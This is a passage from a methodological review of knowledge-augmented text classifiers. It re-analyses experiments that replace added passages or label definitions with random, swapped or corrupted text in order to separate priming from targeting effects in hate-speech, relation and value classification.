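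The flip rate also determines how much the change in accuracy can vary by chance. For a test set of n items, the standard error of the change is roughly √(flip rate / n). For the ironic tweets, this is √(0.084 / 958), or 0.9 percentage points, so a loss of 0.4 to 1.2 points is weak evidence that COMET harmed accuracy.

In Brook and Markov's best system, too, new errors offset some of the corrections. It missed 158 hateful tweets and flagged 187 harmless ones that the plain classifier had labelled correctly. These new errors make up 8% of the test set. If accuracy rose by about three points, as macro-F1 did, the system must also have corrected about 470 of the plain classifier's errors, which means nearly one decision in five changed. Some of these changes probably come from retraining rather than from the added context.

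For the people affected, the decisions that changed matter more than the average accuracy. One of the newly flagged tweets warned readers about what becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. Gemini's context described the movement's white supremacist views, and the classifier apparently attributed them to the person who wrote the tweet.

### Gains that need no knowledge

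Even a large and stable gain in accuracy doesn't show that the knowledge caused it, because adding a passage also changes other things, such as the length of the input. In Lin's design, the input is longer when the linker has found a name in the tweet. If hateful tweets mention more people and places than harmless ones, the classifier can learn to use length as a spurious cue, and any text in place of the passage would provide the same cue.

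A classifier could also learn to match words in the context to the labels without using any facts. Brook and Markov did not mention hate speech in their request to Gemini, but they asked it to point out "any implicit meaning or sarcasm", and irony is one of the six kinds of hate. For one post calling on white people to fight, the context included references to white supremacist ideology and rhetoric that can "incite violence", which is very close to the label "incitement". Such wording doesn't reliably help, though. For a post calling for the killing of all Christians, the context included a statement that many definitions count such calls as hate speech. The plain classifier had flagged this post, but the classifier given the context did not.

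Adding background knowledge may also make the classifier itself larger. Brook and Markov place two vectors side by side, which doubles the input from 768 numbers to 1,536 and adds about 393,000 weights to the first layer of their network. The version without context lacks these weights. Giving it a second copy of the post's own vector in place of the context would have made the two networks equal in size.

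Random variation between training runs can be as large as the effects under study. Over three runs on one Chinese dataset, the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' full system had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. That is nearly as large as the system's 5.7-point gain over the version without explanations on comments with hidden references. Lin's margins of error, 1.3 to 1.5 points, are about what sampling alone would give for 1,000 to 1,500 test tweets, so they may leave out the effect of retraining. Brook and Markov reduced this problem by averaging many runs, but averaging doesn't control for length, vocabulary or network size. Separating the effects of those factors from the effect of relevant knowledge requires a control with random knowledge, which Yeste and Rosso included in their study of human values.

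## Experiments that swap the knowledge for random text

In a random-knowledge control, the experimenter replaces each selected passage with a random one and keeps everything else the same, including the number of passages and their place in the input. The gain from the selected passages then splits into two parts:

selected − none = (random − none) + (selected − random)

The first bracket is priming, the gain from having any such text, and the second is targeting, the gain from the text being relevant. For the invented classifier R, priming was 2 clauses and targeting was 0, because R did as well with random text as with the fitting passage.

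How much counts as priming depends on the random text. A random passage from the same collection shares the selected passage's vocabulary and general subject, so targeting includes only the benefit of choosing the passage well. If random words replace the passage, targeting also includes any benefit from the collection's vocabulary and grammar. Some experiments use random numbers, which contain no language.

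### Retraining or a new prompt

A fine-tuned encoder needs the random passages in training as well as at test time. Suppose an encoder trains on termination clauses paired with termination reasons, and the experimenter then replaces the reasons with passages about volcanoes at test time. The score may drop because the useful information is gone, but also because the encoder had no such passages in training. The experimenter would wrongly attribute the whole drop to targeting. An encoder that trains with random passages can learn to ignore them, or to use whatever they have in common. A zero-shot model has had no training on the task with either kind of passage, so changing the prompt is enough.

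Swapping the passages given to a finished classifier for random text tests whether its decisions depend on them. Retraining with random text instead tests whether developers could have had the same accuracy that way, and it adds chance differences between the two versions of the classifier.

### Random facts and random numbers

Fu and colleagues applied the control to five methods of adding database facts to BERT-era encoders, using 12 datasets. One of them, K-BERT, inserts triples into the sentence. The other four (ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE and KeBioLM) give the encoder a vector for each person, company or other entity in the text. Most of the tasks involve labelling words or names rather than whole texts, such as marking diseases in medical abstracts or choosing the relation between two people. For some tasks, Fu and colleagues also replaced the knowledge with Gaussian noise (random numbers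 scattered around zero). They trained each of their versions five times. The table shows some of the average scores, which are accuracy for KnowBert and F1 for the others.

| Method and task | No knowledge | Matched facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, financial names | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KeBioLM, diseases | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | |
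| KeBioLM, genes | 83.8 | 83.99 | 83.25 | |
| ERNIE, types of entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | |
| LUKE, answers to questions | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBert, word senses | | 69.53 | 69.25 | |

Matched facts scored higher in seven of 15 such comparisons, random facts in seven, and one was a tie. Noise scored within 0.4 points of random facts in every test that included it.

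Targeting was therefore close to zero in most cases, but these figures don't measure priming. Fu and colleagues copied the no-knowledge scores from earlier papers. ERNIE, LUKE and KeBioLM also had extra pre-training on entities, which the swap left in place and which may explain their lead over the plain encoders. It could also explain why random vectors did so little harm, since the encoder may already have held the relevant facts in its weights. K-BERT has no such extra training, so its results are the easiest to interpret.

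ERNIE's result on FewRel is the exception, with targeting of 2.25 points. Fu and colleagues suspect a leak. FewRel's labels are relations from the database Wikidata, and a method called TransE computed ERNIE's entity vectors from Wikidata's triples. TransE adjusts the vectors until

subject + relation ≈ object

so subtracting the subject's vector from the object's gives roughly the vector of the relation, which is the label. A classifier that can do this is looking up the answer. It would fail on a relation that the database doesn't contain.

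They also swapped the entities after training, giving the same ERNIE model first the matched entities and then random ones, and compared the outputs item by item. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of the labels were the same. Only about a fifth of TACRED's examples contain a relation, which makes agreement easier. But even if every changed label had been in that fifth, only about 2% of those examples would have changed.

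Fu and colleagues hypothesise that the databases are too large and complex for the encoder to learn during fine-tuning. ERNIE's contains over five million entities, and the encoder may be unable to learn what so many vectors mean, so they act as noise. Noise can still help, because small random disturbances during training make it harder for a model to memorise its examples. On the entity-type task, matched facts, random facts and noise all reduced the gap between ERNIE's training and held-out losses.

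The FewRel result doesn't fit this explanation well, because ERNIE did use the vectors when they contained the answer, despite the size of the database. For many of the other tasks, a simpler explanation is that the facts were not needed. An encoder can usually identify a company from the sentence, and information about the founder doesn't help it choose the label "company".

### A smaller knowledge base

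To test the idea that too much knowledge is harmful, Fu and colleagues wrote the triples into the text as words and varied their number. As they added more triples per name, the lead of matched over random knowledge mostly shrank. They then proposed a remedy, which replaces the facts about an entity with its type and a broader concept. A sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, for example, gets the addition "Grumpy Cat cat animal". The concepts come from WordNet, a dictionary database with 117,000 of them, whereas Wikidata has more than 80 million entities. With BERT, the F1 scores were:

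| Task | No knowledge | Random concepts | Matched concepts | Priming | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of entity | 73.56 | 75.09 | 75.47 | +1.53 | +0.38 |
| Relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 83.43 | 87.34 | −1.46 | +3.91 |
| Relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 61.04 | 66.54 | −4.96 | +5.50 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that pruning the knowledge is essential, but only the FewRel result supports this firmly. On TACRED, the score with random concepts had a standard deviation of 8.84 points over five runs, so the difference of 5.50 could be chance. On the entity-type task, targeting stayed close to zero. The FewRel gain is believable, because knowing that one name is a person and the other a city rules out most relations. But part of the large targeting figure on FewRel arises because random concepts lowered the score. Matched concepts gained only 2.45 points over plain BERT.

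In another test, ChatGPT answered 44 of 50 TACRED items correctly without added knowledge, 44 with all the triples and 46 with concepts. Two more correct answers are very weak evidence, and this test had no random control.

### Scrambled explanations

An earlier control gave a different result. Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, wrote general statements to help a classifier recognise relations. One task, called Spouse, was to decide whether a sentence presents two people as married, and it had 40 statements, such as "X and Y share a home" and "X is the daughter of Y". ExpBERT pairs the sentence with each statement. A BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another converts each pair into 768 numbers, and a small network learns to predict the label from all these numbers. BERT is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while the small network learns.

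As a control, Murty and colleagues replaced the words in the statements with random words. Every item comes with the same statements, so targeting here measures relevance to the task, not to the individual item. The second task, Disease, was to decide whether a chemical causes a disease.

| F1 | Spouse | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| No statements | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Scrambled statements | 56.4 | 49.6 |
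| Original statements | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| Priming | +3.5 | −0.1 |
| Targeting | +7.1 | +2.8 |

The meaning of the statements accounts for two-thirds of the gain on Spouse and all of the gain on Disease. The number of statements also matters. The score on Spouse was 55.2 with only the ten statements about being married, lower than with the 40 scrambled statements.

Cui and Chen (2023), in *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction*, re-examined the method and concluded that the meaning of the statements is not the main reason it works. They scrambled a growing share of the words, up to all of them, with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders, and in most cases the scores did not drop. They attribute the benefit to "extra context space", the additional input positions the encoder can use when it processes the sentence. To test this, they replaced the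 statements with four vectors of random numbers placed between the two names. The vectors stayed fixed in one version and changed during training in the other.

| Encoder and task | No statements | Original statements | Trained vectors | Fixed random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Spouse | 52.9 | 63.5 | 64.7 | training failed |
| Frozen, Disease | 49.7 | 52.4 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Fine-tuned, Spouse | 75.5 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
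| Fine-tuned, Disease | 57.8 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned, TACRED | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 66.9 |

Much of the disagreement comes from fine-tuning. It raises the plain encoder's score on Spouse from 52.9 to 75.5, and adding the statements then raises it by only half a point. On Disease, the statements lower the score. Scrambled statements do about as well as the originals in a fine-tuned encoder, but the originals add little or nothing there, so the control can't show how much of the benefit of knowledge comes from priming and how much from targeting.

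The success of the trained vectors shows that labelled data can replace the researchers' statements, which is useful because fine-tuning with the statements took 20 to 32 times as long as without them. It doesn't show that the statements' meaning had no effect, because the vectors are no longer random after training on about 22,000 labelled sentences. The fixed vectors are a better test of the effect of the extra space, and with a frozen encoder they either failed or did worse than no statements at all.

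The two studies do conflict on Disease with a frozen encoder. Murty and colleagues lost the whole gain when they scrambled the statements, whereas Cui and Chen lost nothing. For Disease, Murty and colleagues used SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers, while Cui and Chen list only general-purpose encoders. The difference in encoders may explain the conflict, because an encoder trained on little medical text may get no more from "is a side effect of" than from random words. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the random words and the number of training runs also differed.

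On Spouse with a frozen encoder, both studies found that scrambling the statements removes part of the gain, but even completely scrambled statements do better than none. So the meaning of the statements helped an encoder that couldn't adapt to the task, and fine-tuning made most of that help unnecessary. With the statements, the frozen classifier also needed only about 2,000 labelled examples to match what the plain one achieved with 22,000. Cui and Chen found no such reduction after fine-tuning.

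### Random words next to a class name

In image classification, the result can depend on which random text the experimenter chooses. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns both pictures and phrases into vectors, and it classifies a picture by finding the closest phrase, such as "A photo of a waffle." Developers had improved it by having GPT-3 describe each class. They added each description to the class name, for instance that a waffle has a round shape, and averaged the similarities over all the resulting phrases. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced these descriptions with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy on eight datasets was:

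| Text after the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| Descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| Descriptions of another class | 55.03% |

Targeting, the gain from correct descriptions over a control, is −0.01 points when the control is random words and +3.53 points when it is another class's descriptions. CLIP evidently responds to what the descriptions mean, because wrong ones do harm, but correct ones are no better than random words.

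Gibberish helps because every phrase repeats the class name, and averaging over many phrases reduces the effect of any one phrase's wording. Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, removed this effect by using the class name in a single phrase and leaving it out of the descriptions. Random strings then no longer helped, but carefully selected descriptions still did. Their selection method needs a few labelled pictures of each class, which the other methods don't need. Definitions in text classification usually repeat the label's name too, so part of their benefit might come from repetition.

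### Human values in political texts

Yeste and Rosso ran the control on fine-tuned encoders and zero-shot models. Their task is to identify which of 19 human values a sentence expresses, and each input comes with two of the 58 short passages in their knowledge base. A sentence can express several values, but about half express none. The test set has 14,569 sentences.

The experiments used three input lengths: the sentence alone, a window with up to two sentences on either side, and the document. The encoders were two sizes of DeBERTa-v3 (184 million and 435 million parameters), trained on about 45,000 sentences. The zero-shot models were Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (72 billion) and Mistral Large (123 billion). All three date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models would probably score higher. Each cell in the table gives the macro-F1 score without passages, then the score with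 them.

| Classifier | Sentence | Window | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, smaller | .260 / .273 | .280 / .301 | .285 / .314 |
| DeBERTa, larger | .242 / .258 | .207 / .231 | .280 / .294 |
| Gemma 3 | .198 / .219 | .194 / .217 | .181 / .202 |
| Qwen2.5 | .215 / .241 | .193 / .218 | .171 / .194 |
| Mistral Large | .208 / .236 | .216 / .241 | .202 / .220 |

The passages raised the score in all 15 cells. Fourteen of these gains are statistically solid. The larger DeBERTa's gain on documents depends on one of its three training runs.

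Replacing the sentence with the document improved both encoders but lowered the scores of all three zero-shot models. Longer input alone is therefore unlikely to explain these models' gain from the passages.

The smaller encoder had the best score, .314, against .241 for the best zero-shot model. It learned from labelled examples, which the zero-shot models did not have, so the difference is weak evidence about which type of model is better in itself.

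### Priming for the encoder, targeting for Gemma

For the control, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two retrieved passages with two chosen at random from the same 58. They retrained the smaller encoder three times with random passages, but changed only the prompt for Gemma. Gemma's random-passage scores below are calculated from the differences they report, and rounding causes small mismatches.

| Classifier and input | None | Random | Retrieved | Priming | Targeting |
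|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, document | .285 | .311 | .314 | +.027 | +.003 |
| Gemma, sentence | .198 | .206 | .219 | +.008 | +.013 |
| Gemma, window | .194 | .194 | .217 | −.000 | +.024 |
| Gemma, document | .181 | .182 | .202 | +.001 | +.020 |

Random passages raised the encoder's score from .285 to .311, and choosing relevant ones raised it only to .314. Priming, the gain from random passages, therefore made up about nine-tenths of the total gain. It was +.025, +.039 and +.015 in the three training runs. Targeting, the further gain from choosing relevant passages, was +.005, −.003 and +.009, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In a separate check, two trainings of an identical configuration differed by .006, twice the average targeting gain.

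Gemma shows the opposite pattern. On windows and documents, random passages made no measurable difference, so the whole gain came from relevance. On single sentences, random passages helped a little, but relevance added more. Gemma's prompt already contained a one-line definition of every value, which may be why more text about values in general added so little.

Yeste and Rosso conclude that the encoder learns the system of values from the passages during training. Each training sentence comes with two random passages, so each of the 58 passages appears about 1,500 times in a single pass through the data. The encoder could learn what the labels mean from this repetition, whichever passages accompany a given sentence.

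However, all the random passages were about human values, so the control can't separate the effect of knowledge about values from the effect of adding any text. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, pure noise did as well as random facts, and the same could be true here. Retraining the encoder with passages on unrelated subjects would settle the question.

The two classifiers are also less comparable than they appear in the table, because the encoder received less relevant passages and so had less to gain from them. For documents, the program searched with the encoder's whole input, while for Gemma it always searched with the target sentence, which finds a passage on a correct value more often. Yeste and Rosso didn't run the control on an encoder that reads single sentences, where retrieval works best, so a trained encoder might still benefit from better passages.

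### Where the passages enter the encoder

They also compared the three ways of joining passages and document, all with the same retrieved passages:

| How the passages enter | DeBERTa, smaller | DeBERTa, larger |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | .285 | .280 |
| Late fusion | .294 | .280 |
| Cross-attention | .301 | .280 |
| Early fusion | .314 | .294 |

With early fusion, the smaller encoder scored .311 even with random passages, which is higher than it scored with retrieved passages in either of the other designs. For this encoder, where the text entered the model apparently mattered more than which passages were used. But the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, and Yeste and Rosso note that the two more complex designs might improve with further tuning. They did not test either of those designs with random passages.

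### How many decisions changed

Behind the smaller encoder's modest gain are many changed decisions. Adding retrieved passages changed 3.7% of its yes-or-no decisions. Each sentence involves 19 of these, so the set of predicted values changed for 46.5% of the sentences, or about 6,800. Of these changed sets:

- 23% (about 1,560) became exactly right.
- 20% (about 1,350) had been exactly right and no longer were.
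- The remaining 57% were wrong both before and after.

The net gain was about 200 fully correct sentences out of 14,569. Zero-shot models changed more of their decisions, between 5.1% and 12.2%. Their weights stay the same, so the added passages must have caused those changes. Some of the encoder's changes probably come from retraining, but Yeste and Rosso do not report how often two encoders trained separately on the same input disagree.

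The benefit also varied across values. On documents, the smaller encoder's F1 rose by .064 for caring about people close to oneself and by .062 for seeking excitement. It rose by only .001 for tradition and fell slightly for humility, which has only 30 examples in the test set. The larger gains tend to be on values that are easy to confuse with others, as expected if definitions and contrasts help. But the published decomposition covers only the overall score, so random passages may have produced the same pattern.

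Many individual decisions can also differ between selected and random passages when targeting is near zero. Suppose that, out of 1,000 decisions, selected passages correct 80 and introduce 50 errors, while random passages correct 40 and introduce 10 errors. Both raise the number of correct decisions by 30, so targeting is zero. But the selected passages changed 130 decisions and the random ones changed 50. If there are only two possible labels, at least 80 items must get a different label with selected passages than with random ones.

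Roth and colleagues found this kind of difference when they counted changed predictions. Generated descriptions changed considerably more of CLIP's predictions than random words did, even on satellite images, where the descriptions gave lower accuracy (43.29% against 44.31%). With ERNIE on TACRED, by contrast, almost every label stayed the same. The encoder's .311 and .314 could reflect either situation, because Yeste and Rosso compared its decisions with and without passages but did not count how many changed between random and retrieved passages.

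## Experiments with wrong definitions and opposing policies

Some experimenters keep a passage's subject but make its content wrong, instead of replacing the passage with random text. Suppose a classifier receives the termination clause first with a policy that makes termination without notice unfair, then with one that makes it fair. If the decision depends on the policy, the label should change. If the label stays the same, the classifier is using its parametric knowledge or something else in the clause. Testing only a correct policy can't distinguish these possibilities, because the policy and the classifier's own knowledge usually lead to the same label.

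Experimenters normally keep the original labels as the standard, so a score below chance is the clearest sign that the text governs the decision. A score that stays high means that the classifier mostly ignored the text. A score in between is ambiguous: the classifier may have followed the text on some items, or the contradiction may have made its answers erratic. (Reversing a definition also differs from adding an opinion about the item, which can pull the label toward itself without defining anything.)

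### Swapped label definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran this experiment on four zero-shot models: GPT-4 in its June 2023 version, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and Phi-3 with 3.8 billion. All four are old by now. The experiment used four datasets:

- e-SNLI: does a second sentence follow from the first (entailment), contradict it, or neither (neutral)?
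- WellXplain: which of four aspects of wellbeing does a post about mental health concern?
- HateXplain: is a post hateful, offensive or normal?
- WiCE: does the evidence support a claim fully, partly or not at all?

Mohammadi and colleagues put a definition of each label in the prompt and assigned the definitions to the labels in every possible order. With three labels, there are six orders, one right and five wrong. In one of the wrong orders, for example, the definition of "neutral" is given for the label "entailment".

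They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. If p labels are equally common in the data and in the answers, it reduces to

MCC = (p × accuracy − 1) / (p − 1)

Each cell below gives the MCC with the right definitions, then the average over all the wrong orders.

| Model | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
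| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Mistral | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.03 |

The scores nearly always fall, but the size of the fall means little without knowing how far a model would fall if it followed the wrong definitions. The paper doesn't give that benchmark, though it is easy to work out. With three balanced labels, a perfect follower would score as follows:

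| Order of the definitions | Number of orders | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two definitions swapped | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All three moved | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

The average score over the five wrong orders is (3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2. In general, a perfect follower's scores over all p! orders add up to zero, because every label gets every definition equally often. The score for the right order is 1, so the scores for the wrong orders average −1/(p! − 1). For the four labels of WellXplain, this is −1/23, or about −0.04, which is hard to distinguish from the score for guessing.

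GPT-4 was not perfect even with the right definitions. If it had applied the swapped ones with the same skill, it would have scored −0.83/5, or about −0.17, on e-SNLI. It scored 0.74. Let w be the share of its decisions that followed the swapped definitions, while the rest stayed as they were:

0.83 × (1 − w) − 0.17 × w = 0.74

This gives a w of about 0.09, so GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions in at most about one decision in eleven. The share is smaller if confusion caused part of the fall.

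Mohammadi and colleagues write that "models heavily rely on provided label definitions" but also that they "often default to their internal representations", two statements that are hard to reconcile. For GPT-4 on e-SNLI, the second is clearly right. By the same calculation, models could have followed the swapped definitions far more often on the more specialised datasets, in up to about half of GPT-4's decisions on WellXplain and about 60% of Phi-3's on WellXplain and HateXplain. These are rough upper limits, since the labels are not always balanced, and erratic answers would produce nearly the same averages. None of the 16 averages is negative, so none demonstrates reliance on the definitions. Counting how often each model chose the label that fit the swapped definitions would have shown which statement was right.

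In the paper's opening example, Llama 3 follows the definitions and picks whichever label carries the definition of "neutral". The example is not typical, because a model that always behaved this way would have averaged about −0.08 on e-SNLI, and Llama 3 averaged 0.34.

The wording of the definitions may have made them easy to dismiss. The standard definition of entailment is "if the premise entails the hypothesis", which contains the label's own name. Attached to the label "contradiction", it looks like a typing error that a sensible reader might correct. Azizi and colleagues avoided this clash by replacing the option names with A and B, and accuracy was then fairly high with the definitions alone. So the e-SNLI result shows that familiar label names can outweigh a definition, but not that GPT-4 was unable to use one.

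### Corrupted definitions and no definitions

Mohammadi and colleagues also rewrote the definitions to make them wrong. A slightly incorrect definition describes entailment as a hypothesis that is possibly true given the premise, when it should be necessarily true. An incorrect definition describes contradiction as a hypothesis that must be true. Each cell gives the MCC with incorrect, slightly incorrect and correct definitions.

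| Dataset | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | no answer / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.08 / 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.48 / 0.40 |
| WellXplain | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| HateXplain | 0.31 / 0.36 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.11 / 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.05 / 0.07 / 0.09 |
| WiCE | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.05 |

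On e-SNLI, GPT-4 pointed out that the incorrect definitions conflicted and declined to classify. This response, which neither follows nor ignores the definitions, is probably the most useful one for a developer who has made a mistake in a prompt. Strangely, GPT-4 did answer when the definitions were merely swapped, although swapping creates the same kind of conflict. Llama 3 shows a similar gap, at 0.08 with incorrect definitions and 0.34 with swapped ones. The exact wording of a wrong definition evidently matters a great deal, but the paper doesn't explore why.

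Mohammadi and colleagues describe the WiCE scores as nearly flat for all models, but GPT-4's rose from 0.13 to 0.32. Their percentages also make some small changes look large, such as Mistral's "80%" improvement on HateXplain, which is a rise from 0.05 to 0.09.

The scores are also unstable. The paper reports results with correct definitions three times, once for each experiment, and these should be nearly identical. But on e-SNLI, Mistral's MCC is 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32, a spread of 0.19, and Llama 3's is 0.42, 0.36 and 0.35, a spread of 0.07. Swapping the definitions lowered Mistral's score by 0.03, far less than its spread, and Llama 3's by 0.08, only slightly more than its spread.

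The third experiment compared models' scores with and without expert-written definitions. On e-SNLI, definitions lowered every model's score, with GPT-4 falling from 0.86 to 0.80 and Mistral from 0.57 to 0.32. On HateXplain, they raised every score; Llama 3's, for example, rose from 0.14 to 0.23. Entailment is a standard task that appears often in training data, while the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive" in HateXplain is a convention of that dataset. A definition adds more information when the label follows a local convention, such as the rules for one shop's products.

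### Three definitions of hate speech

Definitions don't have to be wrong to conflict. A dictionary, a law and a platform may draw the boundary of hate speech in different places. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions and tested three of them on 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. One came from the dataset itself, a more detailed one from the Macedonian Wikipedia, and a very general one from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The F1 scores were:

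| Model | Dataset's definition | Wikipedia | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Llama 3's answers differed on 54 posts between the dataset's definition and Wikipedia's, and on 48 between the dictionary's and each of the other two, or about 10% of posts in each comparison. Korre and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes randomness from the model's answers, so the wording of the prompt should account for nearly all of the changes.

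Almost all the changes were from "not hateful" to "hateful". Llama 3 flagged 171 posts with the dataset's definition and 219 with Wikipedia's. A net increase of 48 from 54 changes means that about 51 posts became "hateful" and 3 became "not hateful". (The counts published for the dataset's definition imply an F1 of 0.70, not 0.67, so they may belong to the dictionary's definition. In that case, all 48 changes went the same way.) Korre and colleagues found that many of the newly flagged posts attacked liberals, communists or undocumented migrants, and the Wikipedia definition covers political views. The model therefore seems to have followed the definition, but it still didn't flag a post about friends "infected with communism", which the same definition should have caught.

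Llama 3 declined to answer on 5% of posts with the dictionary definition and on 1% with Wikipedia's. Korre and colleagues counted refusals as "not hateful", so up to 25 of the 48 changes between those two definitions may be due to refusals.

They conclude that the models rely more on internal knowledge than on the definition alone. The flip rate can't establish that, because the three definitions agree about most posts and even a model that followed each definition perfectly would leave most labels unchanged. To interpret a flip rate of 10%, we would need to know how many posts the definitions conflict on, and nobody labelled the posts separately under each definition.

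A smaller test on tweets in Levantine Arabic supports their conclusion better. The annotators had used a broad definition covering gender, sexual orientation, religion and more. Llama 3's F1 was 0.32 with that definition in the prompt and 0.74 with definitions from Israeli and Syrian law, although the Syrian one names only race. A classifier that followed definitions closely should do best with the annotators' definition.

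### Definitions built from parts

Korre and colleagues' definitions differ in length, style and content at once. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, avoided this by building definitions from fixed parts. They broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target of the hate, its possible consequences and the exceptions. They wrote one phrase for each element they used and combined the phrases into 17 definitions, so two definitions with the same element also share its wording.

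They tested Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5 on three datasets of 3,901 texts each. HateCheck consists of short artificial posts, each written to test one ability. People wrote many of the posts in Learning from the Worst to fool a classifier. Measuring Hate Speech comes from real social media. The macro-F1 scores, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the 17 |
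|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Models scored higher with the dataset's own definition than with no definition in only four of the nine comparisons, three of them with Flan-T5. The last column overstates how well the built definitions perform, because it shows the best of 17, chosen by test score. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's training data included HateCheck, which could explain its high score there without a definition.

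More informative than these averages is the effect of a single clause on the posts it describes. One clause adds that hate speech can be implicit, through irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Another makes an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. Mistral's error rates on three groups of HateCheck posts were:

| Posts | No definition | With implicit clause | With exception | With both |
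|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but similar to hate speech | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Indirectly phrased hate | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Openly hateful with altered spelling | 20.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 24.2% |

(The figures for indirect hate come from the appendix. The main text repeats two figures from the spelling row there.)

Adding the exception to the implicit clause reduced Mistral's errors on harmless posts by 2.3 points, as it should. But it also raised errors on posts with altered spelling by 4.5 points, even though a post like "I h4te immigrants" doesn't attack someone's opinions and so shouldn't fall under the exception. The exception therefore worked partly by making Mistral less likely to flag posts in general. Llama 3's errors on harmless posts also fell, from 67.2% to 60.3%, but the rate was only 47.6% without any definition. Many of these harmless posts quote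 hate speech to condemn it, which neither clause covers.

Melis and colleagues are among the few who report how much answers vary when nothing in the prompt changes. They ran each model three times with some randomness and measured how many posts got the same answer every time. On HateCheck, without a definition in the prompt, the share was 96.0% for Mistral, 91.3% for Llama 3 and 70.3% for Flan-T5. When three yes-or-no answers are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The expected flip rate between two identical runs is therefore two-thirds of the share of posts with mixed answers, which is 2.7% for Mistral, 5.8% for Llama 3 and 19.8% for Flan-T5. If a study used Flan-T5 with these settings and reported that a new definition flipped a fifth of the decisions, that would be about the same as the variation expected between identical runs.

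### Classifiers that read a policy

An online platform that trains an encoder on its moderation decisions has to relabel data when its rules change. With a model that reads the policy along with each post, it would only need to update the policy text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern a model's behaviour, so platforms shouldn't rely on this approach.

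OpenAI further trained two of its general open-weight gpt-oss models to reason from a policy that the developer supplies at run time. The resulting models are gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. In the main test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model receives several policies at once, and its answer counts as correct only if the labels under all of them are right. The paper also reports F1 on two public datasets, an OpenAI moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to a chatbot.

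| Model | All policies right | OpenAI set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
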